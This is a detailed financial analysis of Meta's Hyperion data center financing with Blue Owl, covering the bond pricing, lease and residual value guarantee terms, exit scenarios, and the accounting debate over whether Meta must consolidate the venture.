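Meta may not pay all of the extra cost. It can leave after the first four years of rent, and by mid-2033 only about $2.3 billion of the $5.0 billion in extra interest would have built up. If it leaves, Meta might instead owe money under its guarantee of the campus's value.

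### The price rise when trading began

Beignet Investor sold its bonds at face value, well below what the market would pay. Within a week they were trading above 110 cents on the dollar, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta’s data center debt* (2025), which cited Trace, the system that records US bond trades. Pimco's holding of about $18 billion had gained roughly $2 billion on paper, and the firm had already sold more than $1 billion of the bonds. A 10-point rise across the whole $27 billion issue is worth $2.7 billion.

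Under the level-payment schedule, the yield at 110 cents on the dollar is about 5.6%. The yield would be 5.8% if Beignet Investor repaid nothing until 2049, so the schedule makes little difference. Investors were willing to hold these bonds at a yield almost a full percentage point below the one Beignet Investor had just agreed to pay.

The next table shows how much that rise reduced the premium over Meta's own debt. The premiums are in basis points and are based on the 5.6% yield (more exactly, 5.59%).

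| Yardstick for Meta's own debt | Premium at issue | Premium at 110 cents | Share that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds due in 2053 | 114 | 15 | 87% |
| 20-year bonds of October 2025 | 137 | 38 | 72% |
| Diameter's comparison | 150 | 51 | 66% |

A literal reading is that investors needed only 15 to 50 basis points of extra yield to hold Beignet Investor's bonds instead of Meta's, and that the other 100 or so basis points were underpricing. A coupon of 5.6% would have saved about $4.4 billion in interest over the life of the debt.

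The small remaining premium makes sense given how little risk the bondholders took on. According to High Yield Harry, Meta promised to cover construction costs above 105% of the budget, which Meta's own announcement doesn't mention. It also promised to pay full rent if the buildings are late and not to end the leases before the buildings are finished. The main risks left to bondholders are a disaster outside Meta's control, which the promise on overruns excludes, and a weak claim, since the company that owes them money owns only a share of one campus. Diameter, which bought some of the bonds, attributed the spread to "complexity and illiquidity" in its letter. It also called the investment a way of "earning excess spread for IG risk" (IG means investment grade), which is close to admitting that the bonds were cheap.

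The underpricing looks smaller on Diameter's own numbers. It reported a gain of eight points, equal to 45 basis points of spread, which would be only 30% of the original premium. But an eight-point rise lowers the yield by about 80 basis points under the level-payment schedule, and by about 65 even for a bond that repaid nothing until 2049. A fall in Treasury yields may account for the difference, or the letter may have used a different measure. If the spread fell by the full 80 basis points, slightly more than half of Diameter's 150-basis-point premium would have disappeared.

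The first trades also probably exaggerate what Meta could have saved. Pimco had sold only a small part of its bonds when the price passed 110, and buyers who would pay that price for $1 billion of bonds might not pay it for $27 billion. A single investor that commits $18 billion will want payment for taking such a concentrated position and for giving the borrower certainty before the deal is public. Ren reported, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives, that Pimco had demanded a higher yield as well as guarantees. Part of the "underpricing" was therefore a charge for size and certainty.

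But Meta had some choice about incurring that charge. Its own bond sale two weeks later drew so many orders that the banks had room to lower the yield before the final pricing, as The DESK noted. In the Hyperion sale, a small group of institutions bought an unfamiliar security privately, so the banks had no comparable competition among buyers to push the yield down. IFR, which had criticized the structure from the start, treated the ten-point rally as a sign that Meta had overpaid relative to its normal borrowing costs. The yields suggest IFR was right, since more than half of the premium, and perhaps two-thirds, bought no protection that investors valued once the bonds were trading.

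Investors who held on to the bonds lost their windfall. By February 2026 the price was 107 cents on the dollar, according to Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, in an interview with Hughes (2026), *Data center financing*. In late July it was about 96 cents, according to *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升* (赵), a Chinese-language article that cites the Financial Times. At that price the yield is about 7.0%, higher than on the day of the sale.

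Much of that decline came from a general rise in interest rates. *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价* (李) puts the bonds at about 225 basis points over Treasuries in July 2026, the same as at issue. Someone who bought at face value and sold nine months later had collected the coupon and lost a little on the price. This makes the original spread look less extravagant, though by July 2026 lenders had absorbed a large amount of AI-related debt issued after Beignet Investor set its terms. The price buyers were paying in October 2025 is therefore a better guide to what Meta gave away that month than the July 2026 spread.

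## What does Meta owe if it stops renting?

Meta can leave Hyperion in 2033, after four years of rent. It would owe no rent for the 16 further years covered by its renewal options, but it might owe a one-time payment under the guarantee it gave the venture. That payment depends on what the campus is worth when Meta leaves, and could range from zero to more than $20 billion.

### The leases

Meta has a separate lease for each property on the campus, according to its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026). Each lease has a four-year initial term and a 20-year limit, and the $12.31 billion of committed rent is the total for all of them. In principle Meta could give up some buildings and keep others.

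The filing gives the total length of the renewals but not the length of each one. If each renewal also lasts four years, Meta could leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045, and the last lease would end in 2049, the year the bonds mature.

A four-year lease is short for a data center. Moody's reports that US data center leases historically ran for 10 to 15 years, and that because of AI, tenants are moving toward terms that match the life of the computing equipment. By 2033 Meta's first processors at Hyperion will be near the end of their useful lives. When Meta considers renewing a lease then, it will also have to decide whether to fill the building with new processors, which costs far more than the rent.

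Leaving before 2033 probably wouldn't save Meta much. Its filing mentions terminating a lease as well as not renewing one, so Meta has some way to leave early. But it reports the whole $12.31 billion as a commitment, which suggests it would still owe the rent for the initial terms.

### The guarantee

Meta can stop renting after four years, but the venture that owns the data center has 20 years of debt. Meta gave a residual value guarantee to address that risk. When it announced the venture, it wrote that it did so "to balance this optionality in a cost-efficient manner". The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, and any payment goes to the venture.

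If Meta stops renting, it pays only the shortfall below an agreed value for the campus. In a 2025 filing quoted by Moody's, Meta wrote that this threshold "effectively begins at $28 billion and decreases over time".

Meta says the payment is capped. The cap appears to be the threshold itself, because Meta includes the full amount, about $28 billion, in its reported maximum loss. Meta would owe that much only if the campus became worthless before the threshold started to fall.

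Like the leases, the guarantee seems to work property by property. Meta now describes the $28 billion as an aggregate and measures any shortfall against "the RVG threshold for that property". This could cost Meta more than a guarantee on the properties' combined value. Suppose Meta leaves two buildings, each with a $3 billion threshold, when one is worth $4 billion and the other $1 billion. Their combined value is $1 billion below the combined threshold, but Meta would owe $2 billion on the second building unless the private agreements let it offset the $1 billion surplus on the first.

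The 16-year limit makes sense if renewals last four years. Under the level-payment schedule used above, Beignet Investor would still owe about $8.5 billion in mid-2045, when the guarantee runs out. If Meta leaves then, the guarantee should still apply. If it renews, it commits to four more years of rent, or about $12.3 billion at the initial average. Beignet Investor's 80% share would be $9.8 billion, slightly less than the roughly $10.0 billion of payments remaining on the bonds. So either the guarantee or the rent would cover nearly all of the debt at every date when Meta could leave.

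Two terms remain private, and both could matter a great deal. Meta pays only "if certain other conditions are met", which it has not disclosed. The shortfall depends on the property's "fair value", which normally means the price in an orderly sale. Few companies could use a two-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana, so an appraiser's estimate might be well above what a buyer would pay, and the guarantee would then not cover the whole loss.

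### An exit in 2033

The following example has Meta leaving every building in mid-2033, when the initial terms end. It uses these numbers and rules:

- **Threshold: $25 billion (assumed).** The actual schedule is private. The threshold starts about 3% above the original debt, and this figure keeps it about 3% above what Beignet Investor still owes.
- **Debt: $24.2 billion (estimated).** This is the balance after four level payments.
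- **Value of the campus: $30 billion, $20 billion or $5 billion (invented).**
- **Division of the cash (assumed).** The venture sells the campus at once for its fair value, without costs. The bondholders get their money first, and Blue Owl's funds and Meta split the rest 80/20.

All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Value of the campus | Meta pays under the guarantee | Bondholders receive | Blue Owl's funds receive | Meta receives as part-owner | Meta's net result |
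|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 24.2 | 4.6 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −4.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −19.8 |

Once the campus's value is below the threshold, a further fall doesn't affect the bondholders or Blue Owl. The venture ends up with $25 billion whether the campus is worth $20 billion or $5 billion, because Meta pays the difference. This puts Meta in much the same position as an owner, except that an owner would also keep most of the gain if the campus were worth $30 billion.

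Blue Owl's funds have less protection than the bondholders. They would get back about $0.6 billion of the $2.45 billion they invested, plus whatever they had received from the rent. This result depends heavily on the assumed threshold. With a threshold of $27 billion, the funds would receive $2.2 billion. With a threshold of $23 billion, they would receive nothing in the two cases where the guarantee applies, and the bondholders would be $1.2 billion short.

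The rule for dividing the cash matters even more. If the venture paid 80% to Beignet Investor and 20% to Meta, Beignet Investor would get $20 billion out of $25 billion, and the bondholders would lose $4.2 billion. With the campus worth $20 billion, Meta would pay $5 billion under the guarantee and get $5 billion back as part-owner, so the guarantee would cost it nothing. A higher threshold wouldn't prevent a loss, because 80% of even the full $28 billion is only $22.4 billion. Bonds with so large a gap seem unlikely to have earned an A+ rating, so the private agreements very likely give Beignet Investor a claim on the cash ahead of Meta's 20%, at least after an exit.

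### Would Meta save money by leaving?

The guarantee changes how much it costs Meta to keep renting. This example takes the worst case in the table and assumes the campus is still worth only $5 billion in 2037. By then the threshold would have fallen to about $21 billion if it kept pace with the debt. The amounts below are in 2033 money, discounted at the 5.44% yield on Meta's 2053 bonds, and leave out Meta's receipts as part-owner.

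If Meta leaves in 2033, it pays $20 billion. If it stays for four more years, it pays rent worth $10.8 billion and then $16 billion under the guarantee, which is worth $12.9 billion in 2033, for a total of $23.7 billion. Staying costs $3.7 billion more than leaving, so Meta would have had to pay an amount equal to about two-thirds of the rent even if it had left.

Leaving is still cheaper if Meta has no use for the buildings, but if they are worth even $1 billion a year to it, the choice is close. If the campus were instead worth $30 billion, Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee and would save the full rent by leaving. The leases therefore give Meta the most freedom to leave when other companies want the campus.

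A slump in demand for AI computing is also the most likely reason for Meta to want to leave, so the guarantee would tend to come due when Meta's own business was under strain. Meta has made at least one other promise that, like the guarantee, grows when demand is weak. It may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, less whatever the provider sells to other customers.

Meta could afford the payment on present figures. It had $81.2 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of March 2026, and its operations produced $32.2 billion of cash in that quarter. A $20 billion payment would hurt, but it wouldn't threaten the company unless its advertising business had also collapsed.

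### The $45.95 billion exposure

US companies must disclose the most they could lose from an entity such as the venture. Meta put that amount at $45.95 billion at the end of 2025 and $45.99 billion for March 2026. The table compares the parts of the two totals, in billions of dollars.

| Component | December 31, 2025 | March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Meta's 20% stake | 1.83 | 2.37 |
| Rent for the initial lease terms | 12.31 | 12.31 |
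| Highest threshold under the guarantee | about 28 | about 28 |
| Expected future payments into the venture (by subtraction) | about 3.8 | about 3.3 |
| Total | 45.95 | 45.99 |

The total hardly changed in the first quarter because the stake rose by $0.54 billion while the expected payments fell by about $0.5 billion. This is consistent with Meta having paid its share of three months' construction.

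More than a quarter of the $45.95 billion is rent, for which Meta gets the use of the buildings, and another $28 billion falls due only if the campus is worth nothing. The total is therefore not a debt. It is also not a forecast, because Meta is unlikely to pay both amounts in full. The threshold falls over time, so Meta could owe the full $28 billion only if it left very early.

However, Meta could end up paying more than this figure. It excludes rent after the initial lease terms, which Meta may well pay. If Meta renews every lease at the initial average of $3.08 billion a year, the extra 16 years will cost $49 billion, more than the whole reported exposure. The figure also includes little or nothing for Meta's promise to cover large construction overruns.

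Meta's guarantees have since grown to a maximum of $41.4 billion for two data center ventures, up from $28.1 billion at the start of the year, according to *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article about Meta's third-quarter report. The $13.3 billion increase presumably comes from the El Paso venture that Meta announced with BlackRock in July, since the Hyperion threshold has little reason to change before the leases begin. Adding only the new guarantee to the March exposure gives about $59 billion, not counting any rent or investment in El Paso.

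Hyperion is also a small part of what Meta has promised to rent. In March 2026, Meta's leases that had not yet begun came to $182.88 billion, more than the total liabilities on its balance sheet at the time. By September they had reached about $355.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Hyperion's initial rent is about 3.5% of that. Meta had another $454.52 billion of non-cancelable commitments, mostly for AI infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*.

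### Why neither promise is a liability yet

The rent stays off the balance sheet for now because the leases have not begun. Until the landlord hands over the property, the commitment appears only in the notes. At the end of March 2026 Meta had recorded $28.0 billion of operating lease liabilities, less than a sixth of the rent it owed on leases that had not begun. (The comparison is a little unfair, since recorded liabilities are discounted and the commitments in the notes are not.)

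In 2029 Meta will have to record a liability for Hyperion, and its size will depend on how many years of rent Meta counts. If rent stays at $3.08 billion a year and Meta discounts it at 5.44%, the liability will be about $10.8 billion for the initial terms alone. Counting one four-year renewal would raise it to $19.5 billion, and counting all 20 years would raise it to $37.0 billion. Meta would also record an asset of similar size for its right to use the buildings.

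Renewals count only if they pass the 70% test of reasonable certainty, but a different test applies to the guarantee. A company normally records a guarantee at fair value from the day it gives it, even if payment is unlikely. But for a residual value guarantee in a lease, the tenant records a liability only once payment is "probable". Payment is probable only if the lease will probably end and the property will probably be worth less than the guarantee's threshold.

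Accountants apply a "probable" test to lawsuits too. On October 21, 2026, a judge in New Mexico imposed a $25 billion civil penalty on Meta. Rijo reports that Meta recorded a loss for the case in its quarterly report the same day, without disclosing the amount, and that it intends to appeal. The Hyperion guarantee could cost a similar sum, but Meta had recorded nothing for it by March 2026 because it judged payments were not probable.

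The two lease tests leave a gap between them. US accounting rules define "probable" as likely to occur, without giving a percentage, but it clearly means more than an even chance. The table shows what Meta would record for the years after 2033 at three invented probabilities of renewal.

| Chance that Meta renews | Rent after 2033 | Payment under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Recorded | Not recorded |
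| 60% | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| 20% | Not recorded | Recorded if the campus will probably be worth less than the threshold |

In the middle row, Meta records neither the rent, because renewal is too doubtful, nor the guarantee, because leaving is not likely enough. But it must either renew or leave. Suppose that renewing means four years of rent worth $10.8 billion in 2033, and that leaving means a payment of $5 billion, as in the middle case of the exit example. With a 60% chance of renewal, the average cost is $8.5 billion, none of which Meta records.

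Meta may not have to pay. If it leaves when the campus is worth more than the threshold, it owes nothing further. The rules leave out a large expected cost, but Meta could still avoid paying it.

Moody's concludes that Meta's disclosures fit this middle case, but Meta has never published its own estimate of the chance that it will renew. Meta may have called payments "not probable" because it expects to stay or because it expects the campus to hold its value. If it strongly expects to stay, the renewals come closer to counting as reasonably certain.

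### Are these rules reasonable?

There is a good case for them. Meta has the right to leave, and if its balance sheet included 20 years of rent, it would list as owed about $26 billion that nobody could yet force Meta to pay. Renewal is also uncertain, because no one knows how much computing capacity Meta will need in 2033 or whether a building designed in 2025 will suit the processors of the time. Moody's criticizes the result but accepts that companies "can justifiably argue" that they are not reasonably certain to renew.

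To record an average of the possible outcomes, Meta would have to estimate the price of a unique property many years ahead. Small changes in its assumptions could move the liability by billions of dollars, and auditors would find the estimates difficult to check. A simple threshold is cruder but harder to manipulate, and investors can at least find the initial rent, the size of the guarantee and the maximum exposure in the notes.

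The strongest reply is that the rules assess the leases and the guarantee separately, although they were designed to work together. The lenders accepted short leases because the guarantee covers the lenders if Meta leaves, so for them the arrangement comes close to a long-term commitment. Meta can keep both promises out of its accounts because each is uncertain enough when assessed alone.

The guarantee also gives Meta an incentive to renew. In the example above, where the campus had lost most of its value, the guarantee made the effective cost of staying about two-thirds lower than the rent. That makes renewal more likely, so Meta should take the guarantee into account when it judges whether renewal is reasonably certain. Moody's notes that economic incentives of this kind used to bring recorded lease terms into line with what companies expected. At Hyperion, the cost of new processors discourages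 renewal, and it is so large that Meta can reasonably claim to be undecided.

On balance, the treatment is defensible before 2029, because the campus is unfinished and Moody's itself considers it reasonable to value such a guarantee at or near zero until the tenant takes control of the property. The objection will become more serious once Meta has moved in, installed its equipment and learned what the site is worth to it. Meta could keep calling both outcomes uncertain for years, and the rules would not require it to publish a new estimate of the payment as the market changed.

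Moody's wants companies to disclose material changes in the expected payment even when the end of the lease is not probable. It doesn't ask for the whole guarantee to go on the balance sheet. This seems sensible, because investors could see the risk growing before 2033 and Meta would not have to claim to know what it will decide. In the meantime, rating agencies can add their own estimates to Meta's debt. Whether Meta should include the venture's assets and debts in its accounts is a separate question, which depends on who controls the venture.

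## Why is the venture's debt not in Meta's accounts?

Meta leaves the venture out of its accounts because it says it doesn't control the venture. Under US rules, a company must consolidate an entity like this one, meaning include its assets and debts as if they were the company's own, only if it has both significant economic exposure to the entity and power over the decisions that most affect the entity's results. Meta's exposure is plainly large, but it says the decisions that matter most are about finding new tenants for the campus and selling its buildings, and that it doesn't make those decisions.

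### How the rule developed

Enron, an energy trading company, kept debts and losses in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. In late 2001 it admitted it should have included some of the partnerships, and went bankrupt weeks later. At the time, a company could usually leave out an SPV if outside investors had put in real equity of at least 3% of the SPV's assets. Many companies used this rule for "synthetic leases", in which an SPV built a property for a single tenant and the tenant guaranteed much of its value.

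In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, created a category called the variable interest entity (VIE). Voting rights don't reliably show who controls a VIE, for example because its owners have put in too little money to absorb the likely losses. The new rule required whoever would absorb most of a VIE's expected losses to consolidate it. If nobody would absorb most of the losses, whoever would receive most of the expected gains had to consolidate it.

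Some banks then got around the calculation by selling outside investors a small security that absorbed just over half of a vehicle's expected losses. Many of these vehicles got into trouble in 2007 and 2008, and the banks rescued them. In 2009 the FASB replaced the calculation with the current test of power and exposure. It also told companies to keep reassessing who has power for as long as they are involved with the entity.

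Hyperion would probably have fared differently under each version:

| Rule | Main test | Likely result for Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2003 | Have outsiders put in at least 3%? | Off Meta's balance sheet, since Blue Owl's funds supplied about 8% of Beignet Investor's money |
| From 2003 | Who absorbs most of the expected losses? | Doubtful, because Meta's guarantee covers the worst losses |
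| From 2010 | Who has both power and significant exposure? | Depends on which decisions matter most |

The 2009 change made it harder for banks to keep the vehicles they had set up out of their accounts, because they usually ran them. It may have made this easier for Meta, since a company can now bear most of an entity's losses and still leave it out of its accounts if someone else makes the key decisions.

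### Applying the test to the venture

Meta classifies the venture as a variable interest entity (VIE). If it were an ordinary company, Blue Owl would probably consolidate it, because Blue Owl owns 80% and the majority owner normally consolidates. Meta doesn't explain the classification in its filings, but a likely reason is its guarantee, which protects the venture's owners from losses that owners normally bear.

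The next step is to determine whether Meta holds a variable interest, which is a stake or contract whose value changes with the entity's results. Its 20% share is one. An ordinary lease at a market rent usually isn't, because the tenant owes the same rent however the landlord performs. But a guarantee of a property's value counts if the property makes up more than half of the entity's assets, and the campus will be nearly everything the venture owns.

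Meta must consolidate the venture if it is the primary beneficiary, which requires both power over the venture and exposure to its losses or benefits. *Beyond the hype*, a joint accounting-newsletter article by Deep Quarry and McKenna, quotes a guide to this test from EY, Meta's auditor. The losses or benefits only have to be ones "that potentially could be significant" to the venture, so Meta's share of them doesn't need to be more than half.

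Meta clearly meets that condition. At the end of March 2026, the most it could lose on the venture was $45.99 billion, 19 times the value of its stake. Meta also had stakes in other VIEs that it didn't consolidate. It valued those at $5.79 billion and could lose no more than that on them. Blue Owl's funds are exposed too.

IFR asked how something can be off balance sheet "while being so clearly on risk". Since 2010, a company has had to include a venture's debt in its accounts only if it has power over the venture as well as exposure to its risks.

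### Which decisions matter most?

In the passage of its 2025 annual report quoted in InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive*, Meta gave only its conclusion that it lacked power over the venture. After critics questioned that conclusion, Meta specified in its next quarterly report that it meant decisions about "remarketing the data center campus", including negotiations with future tenants and sales of individual properties.

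The table lists the main decisions and what each could change for the venture.

| Decision | Who makes it | Possible effect on the venture |
|---|---|---|
| How to build the campus | Meta, as construction manager | Overruns of up to about $1.35 billion |
| How to run and maintain it | Meta, as property manager and tenant | Little while the rent is fixed, more on the campus's later value |
| Whether to renew the leases | Meta, as tenant | About $12.3 billion of rent for each four-year renewal |
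| How to re-let or sell it | Not Meta, according to its filing | The income and sale price of any building Meta has left |

The overrun figure is 5% of the $27 billion budget because Meta has reportedly promised to cover anything beyond that. This promise helps Meta's accounting case. Meta makes the construction decisions, but because it would also bear their worst consequences, those decisions have less effect on the venture's results. Meta's promise to pay rent even if the buildings are late helps in the same way.

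Meta has a good argument that the decisions about re-letting and selling matter most. While Meta is the tenant, it pays a fixed rent and the running costs, so the venture earns much the same whatever anyone decides. The venture's income becomes uncertain only when Meta leaves.

The guarantee doesn't remove that uncertainty, because Meta's payment depends on the campus's estimated value when Meta leaves, not on what the venture later gets for it. In the middle case of the 2033 exit example, Meta pays the venture $5 billion. If the venture doesn't sell at once, it could end up with $29 billion by finding good tenants and eventually selling for $24 billion, or with $21 billion by managing the search badly and selling for $16 billion. The sale prices are invented, but the $8 billion difference is about six times the largest overrun the venture would bear.

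The chance that Meta never leaves does not seriously weaken this argument. In one of the FASB's own examples, a pool of commercial mortgages, most borrowers are expected to pay on time. The most important decisions still concern the loans that default, because those are the loans where a manager's choices change the result.

### The case for consolidation

Critics reasonably reply that the venture can re-let the campus only if Meta leaves, which is Meta's decision alone. A renewal by Meta also brings the venture more money than any single choice the venture is likely to make about a new tenant.

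Meta can answer that a tenant's right to leave is a contract term that gives it no power to run the landlord's business. A department store's decision to renew its lease can determine whether a shopping mall succeeds, but the store doesn't control the mall. The comparison is weaker at Hyperion because Meta is the only tenant and can keep everyone else out for 20 years.

Meta's role also changed little when the venture took over the project. Construction was "well under way" when Meta moved Hyperion off its books, according to a Wall Street Journal column by Jonathan Weil quoted in DSHR's Blog (2025). Meta still manages construction and handles the venture's administration. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron’s Footsteps?* (2026) says the accounting rests on Meta's lack of control, despite its expertise in operating data centers.

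Meta will use all the buildings and decide how to equip and maintain them, and those choices will affect what the campus is worth to the next tenant. That makes Meta more than a hired manager, whose expertise alone wouldn't amount to power because the owner can keep the final say.

Weil's column also questioned whether other companies could use buildings designed for Meta's AI work. According to Deep Quarry and McKenna, he found some of Meta's assumptions about this implausible. If only two or three companies could take over the campus, the result would depend more on whether they wanted it than on how well the venture negotiated. The right to choose the next tenant would then be worth less than Meta's argument implies.

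The answer also depends on the length of the leases. If Meta had committed to 20 years, the venture would have nothing to re-let until 2049, and Meta's use and upkeep of the buildings would probably have counted as the most important activity. The four-year term reduces the lease liability that Meta will record in 2029. It also makes re-letting important enough to support Meta's argument that it lacks power over the venture's most important activity. If Meta became nearly certain to renew, the liability would rise and the argument would weaken.

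### Who decides about new tenants?

Meta says in its filing that it lacks this power but doesn't say who has it. Blue Owl's side is the obvious candidate because it owns 80% of the venture, but the agreements are private, and voting power doesn't always match ownership.

There are three main possibilities:

- **Blue Owl's side decides alone.** Meta's treatment is then right, provided these decisions really are the most important ones.
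- **Both sides must agree.** Meta's treatment is still right. Under the rules, nobody has power over a decision that needs the consent of unrelated parties, so neither partner consolidates.
- **Meta decides, or can overrule Blue Owl.** Meta would then have both power and exposure, and would have to consolidate the venture.

Under the second possibility, Meta could block any new tenant or sale and still leave the venture out of its accounts, because a veto doesn't let Meta carry out a sale that Blue Owl opposes.

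If Blue Owl's side has the power, its funds may not show the campus and the debt as separate items either, because investment funds generally report their holdings at market value instead of consolidating them.

Meta's judgment is defensible on the public terms. Because of the fixed rent and Meta's promises, the main decisions that could change the venture's own results are about re-letting and sale. But a reasonable accountant could give more weight to Meta's control over construction, upkeep and renewal, and reach the opposite conclusion.

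### Would consolidation put the bonds on Meta's balance sheet?

It is doubtful that consolidating the venture would put the bonds on Meta's balance sheet, because they were issued by Beignet Investor, one of the venture's owners, and not by the venture itself. Most people in the debate assume that it would. Deep Quarry and McKenna, for example, write that consolidation "would mean adding billions of debt to its balance sheet".

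A company that consolidates a partly owned entity adds all of the entity's assets and liabilities to its own accounts and shows the other owners' share separately, normally as part of equity. If Meta consolidated the venture, Beignet Investor's 80% would therefore usually appear in Meta's accounts as an outside owner's stake. Beignet Investor's bonds would appear only if Meta had to consolidate Beignet Investor too.

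At closing, Meta contributed assets that it valued at $4.30 billion, net of liabilities, and took out $2.55 billion in cash, according to its annual report as quoted by InvestSkill. That left it with a stake of $1.75 billion. Blue Owl's side put in about $7 billion and, by the estimates above, had about $22.75 billion left in Beignet Investor. The table is in billions of dollars and leaves out fees and any debts of the venture itself.

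| Added to Meta's balance sheet | Meta's actual treatment | Venture consolidated | Beignet Investor consolidated too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1.75 | 8.75 | 31.5 |
| Bonds | 0 | 0 | 27.3 |
| Outside owners' stake | 0 | 7.0 | 2.45 |
| Meta's own stake | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Consolidating only the venture would have made Meta look slightly less indebted. Its liabilities at the end of 2025 would have been about 40% of its assets instead of 41%, because consolidation would have increased its assets but not its liabilities.

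The case for consolidating Beignet Investor is weaker than the case for consolidating the venture. Blue Owl's funds own Beignet Investor outright, and Meta's guarantee goes to the venture, so it protects Beignet Investor only indirectly. But if the private agreements require the venture to pay Beignet Investor fixed amounts or buy back its stake, accountants might treat that stake as a liability, and Meta would then show something close to the debt.

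A separate lease rule could also put a debt-like liability on Meta's balance sheet. A tenant that controls a building during construction must account for it as the owner and record the landlord's spending as a kind of loan. Meta manages the construction, but it says its leases will begin in 2029, so it must have concluded that it doesn't control the unfinished buildings.

### What the auditor's notice means

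EY gave Meta's 2025 accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning it found them fairly stated in all material respects. It also named the consolidation judgment a critical audit matter. Auditors must use this label for any material item that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment to audit and that they discussed, or should have discussed, with the board's audit committee.

Meta's managers made the decision, as the rules require. IFR explains that the auditor, EY, had to read the agreements and test whether Meta's conclusion was supportable. EY wrote that this was "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required". The difficulties it named were identifying the activities that most affect the venture's results and assessing whether Meta has the power to direct them.

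Some commentators took the notice as a warning. Weil called it a red flag in the Wall Street Journal on February 11, 2026. An extract in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* describes such a notice as rare "for a specific, high-profile transaction at a major audit client". Weil's view carries some weight because he was among the first journalists to question Enron's accounts, in 2000.

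IFR went further and told investors to read any critical audit matter as a sign of a "borderline call". It also suggested that an auditor may feel pressure when reviewing a flagship client's conclusions. That pressure is a weakness of a system in which companies pay their own auditors, but IFR gives no evidence that EY gave in to it.

Deep Quarry and McKenna are less alarmed by the notice. They point out that nothing in the auditing standard links critical audit matters with questionable accounting, and that most concern routine but complicated subjects such as uncertain tax positions. EY's other two critical audit matters for Meta that year were of this kind, covering taxes and possible losses from lawsuits. Miguel Minutti-Meza, who chairs the accounting department at the University of Miami, told them most research finds that these notices give investors little new information.

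However, Deep Quarry and McKenna also think this notice deserves attention. It was new in 2025 and concerned a single unusual transaction. They checked a database on February 13, 2026, and found that only a handful of S&P 500 companies had more critical audit matters than the year before, although many had yet to file. One was Tesla, whose auditor, PwC, had added a notice about the valuation of Elon Musk's 2025 pay award.

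The calmer reading fits the definition better, because a judgment can be complex without being a close call. Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta* refers to financing terms that an auditor "calls questionable". EY wrote nothing like that about Meta, but its notice did tell investors which part was hard to judge. EY singled out the choice of which activities matter most, not Meta's exposure, and that choice determines the result.

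EY could have been more helpful by describing the evidence that persuaded it. Its notice leaves out who can approve a new tenant or a sale, which an outsider would need to know to check Meta's conclusion. Deep Quarry and McKenna similarly complain that critical audit matters in general often repeat the accounting rule and the company's own notes.

Meta and Enron both used separate entities to hold debt, which is legal if the company applies the consolidation test properly. But 24/7 Wall St.'s headline goes too far in comparing them. Enron's finance chief ran some of its partnerships himself, and the company misled investors about them. Meta's partner is an independent investment firm, and Meta disclosed the most it could lose.

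### The response from regulators and Congress

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can challenge a company's accounting and make it restate its figures. At an accounting conference in December 2025, two months after the Hyperion deal, Ella Karafiat, a fellow in the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, said data center arrangements may raise variable interest entity (VIE) questions, and that companies need to consider power and economics over the life of the entity. Her statement is a reason to look beyond the construction period, when Meta's role is most visible, but it isn't an endorsement of Meta's choice of activity.

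Deep Quarry and McKenna suggest two explanations for the remarks. The SEC may have been watching the sector because of the sums involved, or a company may have privately asked the SEC for its view before choosing an accounting treatment. The agency doesn't publish such requests, so outsiders don't know whether Meta made one.

On July 30, 2026, William Edick, a securities lawyer in Washington, filed a freedom of information request for any SEC correspondence about how Meta accounts for its venture with Blue Owl, including letters seeking advance approval. Law Street Media reported that the request was still pending and that Edick hadn't said whether he was acting for a client. It also noted that the request was absent from an SEC log of cases in which the agency withholds records to protect law enforcement. That absence is weak evidence that there is no investigation, because the SEC hadn't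 yet answered the request.

The SEC does not appear to have published any finding on Meta's accounting for the venture. Meta still listed guarantees to two data center ventures in its third-quarter report for 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A company doesn't normally report a guarantee to an entity it consolidates, so Meta had probably kept Hyperion out of its accounts.

In April 2026 the FASB's chair, Rich Jones, added a research project on data infrastructure and private credit, which CFO Dive reported could identify improvements to existing standards. The board would still have to propose an amendment and take comments before companies had to do anything differently.

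Accounting Today's *FASB adds projects on private credit, contractual sale restrictions, taxes* mentions two narrower FASB projects related to data centers, one on agreements to buy power and one on payments to customers, so neither would settle who consolidates a venture like Hyperion.

The FASB's Investor Advisory Committee discussed the consolidation rules for businesses in November 2025, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases IAC Meeting Recap* (2026). It returned to data center financing in May 2026, according to Deloitte's *FASB Posts Highlights of IAC's May 28 Meeting* (2026). The committee only advises the FASB, and neither summary reports a recommendation on consolidation.

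Senator Elizabeth Warren and three colleagues were more critical in a January 22, 2026, letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about AI debt (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They used Hyperion as an example and wrote that such an arrangement "conceals the company's true financial condition". Meta's annual report disclosed the venture, the guarantee and the maximum loss a week later, so "conceals" is too strong. Their stronger point is that the arrangement makes Meta look less indebted to anyone who reads only the balance sheet.

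Warren was still pressing the issue in June. She called on Bessent to testify about AI risks as head of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators, according to a June 8, 2026 Senate Banking Committee release. She also asked Blackstone and three other investment firms about their data center holdings. She had not posted any replies by the time of Law Street Media's report.

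A bill described in a Senate Banking Committee release of June 11, 2026, would have regulators collect data on financial institutions' exposure to AI-related debt and shares. The council would then publish a report and recommend ways to reduce the risks. The bill would help regulators find out who holds bonds like Beignet Investor's, but it would not change the test that keeps this debt out of Meta's accounts.

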